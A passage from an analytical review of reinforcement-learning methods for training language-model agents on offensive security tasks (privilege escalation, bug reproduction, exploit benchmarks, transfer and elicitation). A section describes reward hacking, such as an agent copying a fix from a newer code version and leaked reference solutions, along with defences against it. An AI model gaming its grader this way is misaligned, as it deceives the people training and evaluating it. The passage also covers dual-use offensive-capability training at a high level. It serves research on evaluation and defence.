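| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short summary | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The best student learned from a teacher that had no hints and kept its full reasoning. Normann and colleagues suggest that such trajectories include exploration and recovery from mistakes, whereas a teacher that has seen the solution may take steps the student couldn't have worked out. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the teacher's extended thinking mode was on only when it hadn't seen the solution. The unaided trajectories therefore contained much more reasoning to learn from.

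This result needn't conflict with CTF-Dojo's success with write-ups. The teacher models in CTF-Dojo failed on most challenges, so a hinted solution was often the only one available. DeepSeek V4 Flash could solve tasks from all ten generators unaided within a few tries, so the researchers could be selective about which solutions they used.

The second stage is RLVR. By this point, the student solved about three-quarters of the validation runs, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. It attempted each task eight times, and each attempt earned

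reward = ±1 + 0.1 × speed bonus − 0.05 × tool error

The first term is +1 if the model gains root and −1 otherwise. Only successful attempts earn the speed bonus, which is 1 − C/540 with a minimum of zero, where C is the time in seconds spent on the model's responses and commands, with individual delays capped. The last term applies once if the model makes an invalid tool call or none at all.

A success that takes 108 seconds therefore earns 1.08, a success that takes 270 seconds earns 1.05, and a failure earns −1 however quickly it ends. This avoids the problem with Bradway and colleagues' per-turn penalty, which can favour failed attempts that end early. The speed bonus also gives the model something to learn from when all eight attempts succeed. Normann and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the speed differences of a few hundredths of a point stay small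 compared with the two-point gap between success and failure.

They also tried a bonus for using fewer rounds, which seems like a more direct way to reward what they planned to measure. At their best, models trained with either bonus succeeded in 90% of validation runs, compared with 88% for models rewarded only for root access. That difference means little with 100 runs behind each figure. But after 1,000 training steps, success had fallen to 75% with the round bonus, 83% with no bonus and 87% with the time bonus. Success on the training tasks stayed high throughout, so the models were probably overfitting, or becoming too specialised in the tasks they practised. Agents trained with the round bonus often tried familiar attacks in their first round, before looking for evidence of the weakness. For the final model, PrivEsc-LLM 4B, the researchers chose the time bonus and stopped training at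 step 300.

Normann and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that applied RLVR to an interactive security task. This claim looks wrong, since Muzsai and colleagues had done so in June 2025 and *Pentest-R1* followed that August. The study is more distinctive for how carefully it separates training from testing.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

The final test is an existing set of 12 Linux scenarios. If the passwords, filenames or solutions from those scenarios had appeared in training, a high score might reflect memory and not skill. Researchers call this leakage, and Normann and colleagues took several precautions against it:

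- They removed the test's passwords, program names, file locations and similar details from the lists that the generators draw on.
- They scanned every training trajectory for those details and rejected any that matched.
- They chose the reward, the training settings and the stopping point using a separate set of generated machines, and ran the 12 scenarios only at the end.

The last precaution matters because researchers can also cause leakage. If they had trained ten versions and kept the one with the best test score, that score would have overstated the model's skill, even though no version had trained on the test. The validation machines also used different values from the training machines. For example, in one family involving programs with excessive permissions, the training machines used 24 such programs and the validation machines used three others.

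These controls rule out memorised details, but not familiarity with the type of problem. Normann and colleagues chose the generators to cover most of the test's problem families, and ten of the 12 test scenarios belong to a family that the model had practised. The eleventh involves a simple permissions mistake that the untrained model could already exploit. The twelfth involves escaping from a container to the machine that hosts it, a family they deliberately withheld from training.

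### Results and the withheld family

Each model attempted every scenario ten times, for 120 runs in all. The costs below include failed attempts, and I have scaled them up to a thousand successes.

| Model | Root within 20 rounds | Estimated cost per 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $4.14 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | $2.69 |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B (imitation and RLVR) | 93.3% | $2.13 |
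| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 80.8% | about $12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% | $4.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $175.90 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 17 successful runs, 11 of them in two scenarios where the imitation-trained model had tried too few passwords or hadn't finished a multi-step attack in time. Tripling the limit to 60 rounds in a later rerun didn't close the gap, raising the imitation-trained model's success rate only from 80.8% to 82.5%. PrivEsc-LLM also gained root within five rounds in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7.

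PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in all ten runs on each of 11 scenarios, but in only two of ten on the container escape, the one scenario from the withheld family. Its overall score of 93.3% therefore mostly reflects performance on familiar problems, and might have been far lower if half of the scenarios had come from unpractised families.

In the failed runs, the model noticed the relevant access every time and usually became root inside a container, but it didn't turn this into control of the host machine. It then repeated much the same steps until it ran out of rounds. Gemma 4 31B solved this scenario all ten times without any special training, probably because a larger model absorbs more knowledge of such systems before any security training. Normann and colleagues suggest that their base model knew too little about containers, and that reinforcement learning tends to strengthen behaviour a model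 already has.

This evidence comes from one task family and ten runs. Perhaps container escape is harder for a 4-billion-parameter model than the other tasks, and practice would have helped only a little. To find out, researchers would need to withhold each family in turn and retrain the model each time.

The clean split between familiar and unfamiliar families also seems to have been slightly lucky. In the rerun, PrivEsc-LLM failed 24 of 240 attempts with the same prompt, a success rate of 90.0%. If the attempts were spread evenly across scenarios, only 20 were on the container scenario, so at least four failures happened elsewhere. The model was still very reliable on the families it had practised, and changing the prompt moved its overall score by only about three points.

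Developers therefore seem able to train a cheap, specialized model for a narrow task with a clear success check, at least if they can generate the right kind of practice problems. The evidence that this training can make a small model broadly capable is much weaker. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero tested their models on a broad range of challenges, and the models still failed most of the harder ones. PrivEsc-LLM performed reliably, but its test mostly covered the kinds of problems it had been trained on.

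### Cost, privacy and misuse

Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 83 times as much per success as PrivEsc-LLM. At that rate, the savings cover the estimated $121.08 spent on training after roughly 700 successes. The training figure includes only processor time for the two final runs. It omits the cost of collecting trajectories, comparing designs and evaluating the results, so building a similar specialist from scratch would cost more.

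The financial case for training the small model is also much weaker when the alternative is the teacher, which is more reliable and costs only about a quarter of a cent more per success. By my arithmetic, it would take around 47,000 successes to recover the training cost, and few organisations need that many.

Privacy is the better argument for a small model. An agent that examines a company's computers sees passwords, configuration files and other sensitive data. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, the provider receives this data and may log or retain it. Normann and colleagues argue that this prevents many defenders from using the strongest models. The teacher's weights are public, but they take up about 160 gigabytes. PrivEsc-LLM needs about 8 gigabytes and runs on a single consumer graphics card, so a security team could use it to look for weaknesses without sending any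 data outside the company.

An attacker would value the same properties, because a local model costs almost nothing to run and has no provider to notice suspicious use or suspend an account. Normann and colleagues acknowledge the dual-use risk and point out that they used only documented weaknesses in isolated containers. They released the code, model and trajectories so that others could verify the work and build defences. The CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero papers describe the spread of advanced security capabilities as "imminent" and acknowledge that their methods make such training easier for attackers too.

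Every machine in the PrivEsc-LLM test had a weakness to find, so the test didn't measure false alarms or whether the agent stops when there is nothing to find. A defender needs to know whether a failed run means that the machine is secure, whereas an attacker can just try another machine. The container scenario suggests that a failure may only mean that the weakness belongs to a family the model never practised.

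## What happens when security tasks enter large-scale reinforcement learning?

PrivEsc-LLM was trained on only one security skill. Large developers usually train one model for many uses, so they combine security tasks with programming, office work and web design in a single training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the LLM-Core team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes such a run in detail.

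The larger of Xiaomi's two main models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is open-weight and has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. The smaller, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, has 310 billion parameters. After pre-training, further training on recordings of agents at work, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, generating attempts and updating the model each took about 44% of that budget, and grading took the rest.

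Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts, three times as many as Muzsai and colleagues used in their entire run. The average attempt was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. Programming made up 68% of the tasks and security only 4%, and the rest were general tool use, visual design and instruction-following. If every step had that mix, each included about 63 security tasks and 1,000 attempts at them. Xiaomi's timeline of the run covers 30 steps, which would mean about 30,000 security attempts in total.

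Keeping even a small share of security tasks in the mix takes some engineering. Across 25 sources of training tasks, the average time per attempt varied 66-fold. If the system trained on whatever finished first, quick tasks would crowd out slow ones, so a scheduler starts more attempts at the slow tasks and holds each source to its share of the batch. Mixing tasks also means that a failure in one source can stop the whole run. Flash's training stopped between steps 15 and 16 when the machines running the security tasks crashed.

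### Reproducing known bugs

Xiaomi's security task is to reproduce a known bug. The agent gets a real program's source code, a runnable compiled copy, and a description of one flaw, and must construct an input that triggers the flaw. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. It supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed bugs, which *MiMo-V2.6* describes as more than any other kind of security task can offer.

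These weaknesses are accidental, and the agent proves its success by crashing the program rather than recovering a flag. But a large C or C++ program may have dozens of reachable crashes, so a verifier that accepted any of them would reward the agent for finding the easiest one.

To identify the right crash, Xiaomi uses a sanitizer, a checking tool compiled into the program that stops it at a memory error and reports what went wrong and where. For example, if the original report for an image library records a heap buffer overflow (an access beyond the end of a block of memory) in a function called `read_palette`, the agent earns the reward only if its input produces the same type of error in the same function. A heap buffer overflow in `read_header` would earn nothing. The verifier compares the two reports by matching text, which takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer. Xiaomi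 also writes the task description from the original report, so the description gives the agent the exact error and function that the verifier checks.

CyberGym, a public benchmark for the same skill, runs the input on the program before and after the official fix and accepts it if only the older version crashes. This check can wrongly accept or reject inputs. An incomplete fix leads it to reject correct answers, and unrelated changes between the two versions can change the result.

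A language model could also judge whether the crash fits the description, but Xiaomi rejected this because such a judge may give different verdicts on the same input. Even a fairly good judge would do a lot of damage on hard tasks. Imagine one that is right 90% of the time, and an agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge would approve nine of the ten real successes, along with 99 of the 990 failures. More than nine in ten rewards would then go to failed attempts. (Xiaomi does use models as graders for programming, mainly to compare the quality of solutions that have already passed the tests.)

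Text matching can make mistakes too. It can't distinguish two different bugs of the same type in the same function, and a single bug may cause crashes in different functions depending on the input. But it at least gives identical inputs the same reward on every attempt.

### Gains on security tests

The clearest evidence of what the security tasks add comes from a much smaller model. Xiaomi trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, to imitate MiMo's trajectories, which raised its score on a small version of Xiaomi's own security benchmark from 5.7% to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 bug-reproduction tasks then raised the score to 47.0%. As with PrivEsc-LLM, most of the improvement came from imitation. But the 15.7-point gain from reinforcement learning tied for the largest among 11 tests covering programming, security, general and visual work.

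Xiaomi built this benchmark itself, and its tasks follow the same distribution as the training tasks, so the gain may not carry over to an independent security test. Random-Crypto's test puzzles had the same limitation.

Xiaomi tested the large models more widely. Two of the tests go beyond reproducing a bug. ExploitGym requires a working exploit, and *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets through 16 stages between reaching the faulty code and running its own code. In SEC Bench Pro, agents must reproduce complex bugs from written reports. The scores below are percentages, and a dash means Xiaomi gives no score.

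| Test | Previous model (V2.5-Pro) | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own security benchmark | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – |
| CyberGym, corrected by Xiaomi | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |

Reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of these large improvements, because the new models also had different earlier training. After the main run, Xiaomi also used distillation, in which a model learns from other models' outputs, to combine the skills of several specialised teacher models. The zero in the first row is odd for a model that scored 40% on CyberGym, a test of much the same skill. Perhaps Xiaomi selected tasks that the old model failed, or the old model couldn't handle the format. Xiaomi reports that scores on its own security benchmark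 rose during reinforcement learning, which is better evidence that the training helped.

Flash and Pro score almost the same on the two tests closest to their training task, but Pro scores about three times as high on ExploitGym and nearly twice as high on ExploitBench. Training on triggering bugs seems to have brought the smaller model level with the larger one at that skill, but not at exploitation. This evidence is only suggestive, because both models are close to the maximum on CyberGym and a harder test might separate them.

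*MiMo-V2.6* calls bug reproduction a foundation for exploit development, privilege escalation and CTF challenges. That's reasonable, since an attacker usually has to trigger a flaw before exploiting it, but the remaining steps can be much harder. Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The models often made V8 crash, but only one got it to run code of the model's choosing, and only for one flaw.

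Xiaomi published about 1,000 of the security tasks with their verifiers, as well as the 9-billion-parameter model and the training software. Other researchers can therefore check the smaller experiment, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat or extend it.

### Training only the plan

Few research groups can afford to generate billions of tokens for a single training step. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of text that reinforcement learning has to act on by training only a planner, a model that writes a strategy of at most 2,000 tokens. The strategy describes where to look in the code, what kind of input to construct and how to test it. A second model, the executor, carries it out. The executor's weights never change, so it can even be a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain.

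The planner is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Du and colleagues trained it on 260 bug-reproduction tasks from CyberGym and tested it on 200 others. For each training task, it wrote two groups of eight strategies. Each strategy in a group came from a different prompt, so that the planner wouldn't propose the same idea eight times. For example, one prompt suggested a file-format error and another suggested changing an existing test file. GRPO then compared the results within each group.

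The executor still had to make a full attempt for every strategy, so one pass through the training tasks took 4,160 attempts. To learn something from the failures, Du and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with graded milestones:

| Furthest point reached | Points | Reward, log(1 + points) |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 |
| Found the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Constructed a test input | 1.5 | 0.92 |
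| Submitted it | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Server accepted it | 4 | 1.61 |
| Program ran without crashing | 5.5 | 1.87 |
| Program crashed in the wrong way | 8 | 2.20 |
| Target bug reproduced | 12 | 2.57 |

There is also a small bonus for short strategies and a penalty for attempts that run out of time or use an invalid format.

Du and colleagues say this schedule keeps full success dominant because the final step is worth four points. The logarithm largely removes that dominance. In the reward the planner trains on, the final step, from a wrong crash to the right one, adds 0.37, less than the 0.51 added by going from finding the code to constructing an input.

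Suppose that in a group of eight strategies, four produce an input that the executor never submits, three cause the wrong crash and one reproduces the bug. Leaving aside the length bonus and the penalty, GRPO gives the successful strategy an advantage of +1.38 and each wrong crash +0.85. With a reward only for success, the advantages would be +2.65 and −0.38. Milestone rewards therefore make wrong crashes more likely in such a group, even though Xiaomi designed its verifier to avoid rewarding them.

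In the tests, this didn't cause an obvious problem. Across all three executors, the number of tasks on which the best result was a wrong crash fell from 62 with the untrained planner to 35 with the trained one. The next table shows the share of the 200 test tasks solved within eight attempts. "Notes" means the system records the results of each attempt for use in the next.

| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | GLM 5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
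|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 42.5% | 54.5% | 63.0% |
| Notes without a separate planner | 53.0% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Untrained planner | 45.0% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Trained planner with notes | 60.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% |

The planner trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as its executor, but its strategies also helped the other two models. This suggests the planner learned something about finding bugs, not just how to instruct one model.

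How much the training helped depends on the comparison. The trained planner beat the untrained one by 12 to 15 percentage points, but the untrained planner did worse than using notes without a planner. The full system beat notes alone by only 4 to 7.5 points. The smallest gain, with GLM 5.1, comes from eight tasks out of 200 and could be partly luck. With GPT-5.4 mini, the trained planner without notes solved 45.5% of tasks, just three points more than independent attempts. So the planner seems to need a record of earlier failures to help much over eight attempts.

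Du and colleagues also ran into the weakness in CyberGym's before-and-after check. On three of the 200 tasks, the verifier rejected the benchmark's official solutions because they crashed both versions of the program. The team kept those tasks in the total, which slightly lowers every score.

On safety, they argue that the planner adds no new ability to execute attacks, because it only chooses strategies for an existing model. I find this only partly reassuring, since the same results show that a small, trainable planner can make a stronger model noticeably better at reproducing vulnerabilities.

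### Programs with more than one bug

Xiaomi describes the target bug to the agent, as do Du and colleagues, but someone looking for unknown flaws has no such description. Training could instead ask the agent to find any bug in a program, but then it can keep submitting the easiest one and learn little else. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026), a summary of a talk by Brumley, calls this the multi-vulnerability problem. Using only programs with exactly one bug isn't practical. According to the summary, half of the hand-made challenges in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge turned out to contain flaws their designers didn't know about.

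Naming the faulty function, as Xiaomi does, solves the grading problem but does much of the searching for the agent. Brumley, who is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, proposes an "audit task" instead. The agent looks for as many bugs as it can find, and a verifier checks each one by running the submitted input. It then groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, so that several routes to one bug count once. ZenML describes a score that multiplies two fractions:

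score = (known bugs found / all known bugs) × (verified bugs found / bugs submitted)

For example, an agent might submit five inputs to a program with four known bugs. Two inputs trigger known bugs, one triggers a new bug and two do nothing, so the agent scores (2/4) × (3/5), or 0.30. It would have scored 0.20 without the new bug, so it gets credit for a discovery the environment's builders hadn't anticipated. They can then add the bug to the known set. An agent that submitted 100 inputs and found only the four known bugs would score 1 × (4/100), or 0.04, which discourages guessing.

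Bugcrowd sells environments of this general kind to AI developers, using technology from Mayhem Security, which it acquired. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, traces Mayhem to Brumley and Thanassis Avgerinos, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, and to the techniques behind the Cyber Grand Challenge. In its launch press release, Bugcrowd (2026) advertises "hundreds of thousands" of environments that are made from real flaws in open-source software and cover detection, exploitation, patching and audits. If the patching tasks work as described, they provide practice in repairing flaws, which ordinary jeopardy challenges leave out.

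Bugcrowd also says in its press release that leading providers of language models already use the product, but doesn't name them. Bugcrowd's *Reinforcement Learning Infrastructure (Cybersecurity)*, a job advertisement reposted on a recruitment site, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. These claims come from the seller, not the developers. The press release gives no results for any model trained in the environments, and neither document shows how much security training any of these companies does or what it has achieved.

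The published design of ExploitBench, a benchmark whose checks could in principle also supply training rewards, shows more clearly how a strict verifier works. When an agent claims that it can read protected memory, the verifier puts a fresh random value there and requires the agent to report it. The agent can experiment on its own copy of the program, but the verifier tests submissions on separate, untouched copies. Lee and Brumley chose such checks over a model judge because judges' biases vary from model to model. ExploitBench awards separate credit for each of its 16 stages, as Mastermind does for its milestones, but most ExploitBench stages require the agent to demonstrate a new ability on the running program.

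### Cheating and repairing the verifier

Even a check that grades answers correctly is of little use if the agent can find the answer in the environment. Earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Xiaomi's published examples all come from programming. In one, an agent that had to fix a bug in an old version of a program installed a newer version and looked up the fix there. Copying that fix would make the program pass its tests, but the agent wouldn't have worked out the repair itself.

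To try to prevent this, Xiaomi trained the models before reinforcement learning on examples in which MiMo recognises such a shortcut and returns to the task. For the programming environments, it cut off network access and removed later versions of the code and leftover files that could reveal the solution. A separate "hack agent" then searched for remaining shortcuts, and the team closed them and reran the agent until it found none. During training, a grader reset the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that a programming attempt had relied on a leaked answer.

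Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run. In a single batch, 2% is about 500 attempts, and the figure excludes any cheating that nobody detected. It is also weak evidence of how common cheating was on the security tasks, because they made up such a small part of the run.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another team's large training run, notes that Xiaomi's published programming environment still contained reference solutions on a separate branch of the code's version history. If this environment went through the same screening as the others, the hack agent missed a fairly simple leak. The Avalon-M1 team made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during its own run, and says the environments were properly tested only once increasingly capable agents were trying to maximise the reward.

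Repairing faulty tasks by hand is slow. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per affected task. At that rate, 10,000 faulty tasks would take one engineer more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Bug reproduction takes less work to check because one rule covers thousands of programs, but a mistake in that rule would affect all of them.

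Automating the repairs would help, but developers need verifiers that can also withstand the next model. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaker models could protect verifiers against stronger agents. They first moved the verifier into a separate sandbox that the agent couldn't alter. One copy of a weaker model, with the advantage of seeing the verifier's code, then looked for ways to earn the reward dishonestly. Another copy fixed the weaknesses it found, and the process repeated on each new version.

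The repairs made cheating by stronger models much less common, and honest attempts succeeded about as often as before. Repeated rounds worked better than collecting many attacks and making a single repair. But stronger agents still often succeeded in cheating when they, too, could read the verifier's code. The system also had to test every repair against known honest solutions and a fresh attempt at the task, because without these checks it often blocked legitimate answers along with the cheating.

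Security training may need this kind of protection more than most, because an agent that gets better at finding flaws in software may also get better at finding them in the software that grades it. Zeng and colleagues have so far tested the method only on command-line tasks and programs for graphics processors, and they leave its use during reinforcement learning to future work.

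## How much of the gain comes from ordinary programming training, tools and computing budget?

A model's score on a security test can rise without security training. Xiaomi's large models improved after a run with seventeen times as many programming tasks as security tasks. Other developers' releases are even harder to interpret because they publish less about what they changed.

A higher score has four possible explanations, and several can be true at once. The developer may have trained the model on security tasks. Training on programming or other agent work may have carried over to security, which researchers call transfer. The testers may have got more out of an unchanged model by improving its prompts and tools, which is elicitation. Or they may have let it work for longer. (Researchers often count a bigger computing budget as elicitation too, but anyone with money can buy one, so it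 deserves separate treatment.)

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Security training | Swap some ordinary training tasks for security tasks | Starting model, amount of training, harness, token budget |
| Transfer | Add programming or office tasks, but no security tasks | Starting model, harness, token budget |
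| Elicitation | Prompts and tools | Model, token budget |
| Computing at test time | Token budget | Model, prompts, tools |

The last two comparisons need fairly little computing. The first two require several training runs of each kind, since two runs with the same recipe can produce different results.

Even good experiments wouldn't give the model and the computing budget each a single share of the gain. For example, an old model might solve 20% of tasks on a small budget and 30% on a large one, while a new model solves 40% and 70%. Going from the old model on the small budget to the new model on the large one gains 50 points. If the testers switch models first, the new model accounts for 20 points and the budget for 30. If they raise the budget first, the budget accounts for 10 and the new model for 40. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new model gains more from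 the extra budget than the old one does.

### What developers say about their own models

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Too much changed between the two models to attribute this 49-point gain to a single cause. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the newer model was trained on agent tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine, computer use "and more". It was also the company's first model with built-in training for compaction, which condenses the record of earlier work so that the agent can continue after filling its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens on a single task. The gain could therefore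 come from better programming, from training on security tasks that "and more" may cover, or from keeping track of earlier work during long challenges.

OpenAI seems to have changed its approach by February 2026, when it released another coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports that OpenAI called it the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, and SecurityBrief Asia, another technology news outlet, also mentions such training. If that's accurate, the jump to 76% came before OpenAI trained any model directly for this purpose, which makes transfer, elicitation or budget a more likely explanation for the earlier gain. But CTF challenges also require other skills, and the statement doesn't rule out earlier practice on those, such as solving cryptography puzzles.

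Anthropic's case is similar. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to secondary accounts of the assessment, Anthropic says it did not explicitly train these skills and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also regarded such capabilities as a by-product of broader progress in these three areas.

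That explanation is plausible, but security training is hard to separate from ordinary programming training. Repairing a login page that accepts empty passwords, for instance, gives an agent practice in both. A developer could train a model on thousands of such repairs and still truthfully say that it had no security-specific training programme.

None of these statements comes with a controlled experiment, in which the developer trains one copy of a model with security tasks and another without them. Developers know far more about their training data than outsiders do, so their accounts deserve some weight, but without running that comparison they can't be sure either.

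Anthropic has published a narrower comparison that at least deals with the harness. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report results on ExploitGym, which asks for working exploits for 898 known and patched flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them using the intended flaw, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Both models ran in the same harness, Claude Code, with identical prompts and a two-hour limit. Better tools are therefore an unlikely explanation for a tenfold difference. (A time limit isn't quite the same as a fixed computing budget, since a faster model can produce more tokens in two hours.)

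The comparison doesn't show which part of Mythos Preview's training produced the improvement. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are a 17.5% success rate, and Xiaomi reports almost the same score, 17.8%, for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which did practise reproducing bugs. Different teams ran the tests, possibly with different settings, but the scores suggest that a model can reach this level with explicit security training and, if Anthropic's reported account is right, without it.

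### Controlled studies of transfer

Researchers outside the largest companies have tested transfer more carefully, though with smaller models and mostly on office work, shopping and games. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that practised in a single environment usually improved in unfamiliar ones too, but a large gap remained between those and the one they had practised in. Transfer worked well between WebShop, a simulated shop, and SearchQA, a question-answering task, probably because both involve searching.

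Training could also teach bad habits. BabyAI, a simple simulated world, gives the agent a list of available actions at every step. Agents trained there came to depend on the list, and their reasoning over long tasks got worse. Agents trained on CTF tasks could similarly come to rely on regularities such as a known flag format and a guarantee that some weakness exists.

*CrossEnv* (2026) took the opposite approach and generated training tasks that each combine several environments. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all improved on combinations they hadn't practised. The training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls, but the researchers also tested the models on tasks whose reference solutions took 16 to 18 or 24 to 28 calls. The two larger models improved at both lengths during training. The smallest got worse at the longer tasks late in training, so perhaps a model needs to be a certain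 size before practice on short tasks helps with long ones.

The study with the most bearing on programming is by researchers at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, file systems, web browsers and similar tools. None of the tasks involved software engineering. The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then practised the same tasks by reinforcement learning. These are its scores with one attempt per task:

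| Test | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same collection | Office work | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Varied tool use | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing and extending real programs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

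The gain was largest on the familiar tasks, but the model improved on all five outside tests. Toolathlon is the least independent of these, since the training environment reused some of its tools. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so a 5.8-point gain is about 42 more solutions. Its maintainers have since found many of its tasks faulty, but both versions of the model attempted the same tasks. Terminal-Bench 2 has fewer than a hundred tasks, so its 2.8-point gain is two or three more solutions.

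Mehta and colleagues also compared the model's behaviour before and after training. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It reread less information, and its average patch shrank from about 416 added lines to 112. In one task, both models had to deal with an outdated test that checked for the old behaviour. The original model responded by restoring the behaviour it had been told to change, while the trained model recognised that the test was out of date.

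Some of the improvement may reflect greater effort. Attempts that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could earn up to 0.4 out of 1 for making tool calls, using several tools and finishing normally. An attempt that met two criteria out of ten could earn 0.4 instead of 0.2. However, the training didn't directly reward running formal tests or keeping to the original goal, so changes in those behaviors are better evidence of transferable habits. The researchers ran the full training only once, and the design doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning.

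These habits should help in a CTF challenge, where an agent also has to keep a goal in mind, check its results and avoid repeating itself. But none of the three studies reports a security test, and the gain was smallest on the closest benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. Training on ordinary agent work probably improves hacking too, but these experiments can't show by how much, or whether it improves specialised skills such as turning a crash into an exploit.

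### Better prompts and tools

The case for elicitation rests partly on older results. In December 2024 Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a score of 95% on InterCode-CTF, the set of student puzzles. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* compares this with 29% and 72% in earlier work. The team used available models, without training them for the task, and gave them fairly simple prompting, ordinary hacking tools and several attempts at each puzzle.

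The rise from 29% to 95% overstates the effect of the harness, because the earlier teams used different models and extra attempts raise a score by themselves. Still, someone who saw only the 29% might have concluded that language models were poor at puzzles for high-school students, when a better setup with a current model could solve nearly all of them.

In 2025 Palisade opened two CTF competitions to AI teams so that outsiders would try to get the best performance out of AI models. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* that the best AI entrants finished in the top 5% of one event with about 400 teams and the top 10% of another with about 8,000. The result suggests that an evaluator working alone may miss setups that competing teams will find. It doesn't show how much of the performance came from the harness, because entrants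 could choose both their models and their tools.

More recent evidence suggests that a good harness cannot make up for a weak model on the hardest tasks. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and all models can use the same harness with a limit of 300 turns. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing for 21 of the flaws in that harness, while no other model did so for any. The only other model on the leaderboard to succeed used a proprietary harness, and it did so for two flaws. That harness may well have raised the model's count from zero to two, but Mythos Preview succeeded on about ten times as many flaws with the standard one.

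A skilled user can also improve results by persisting. OpenAI describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. He first asked the model to examine the patch and identify the flaw. When that failed, he switched to many prompts, each building on the last. This is a vendor's anecdote about one expert, but it illustrates a general problem for evaluators, because a tester who had stopped after the first few prompts would have recorded a failure.

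### Larger computing budgets

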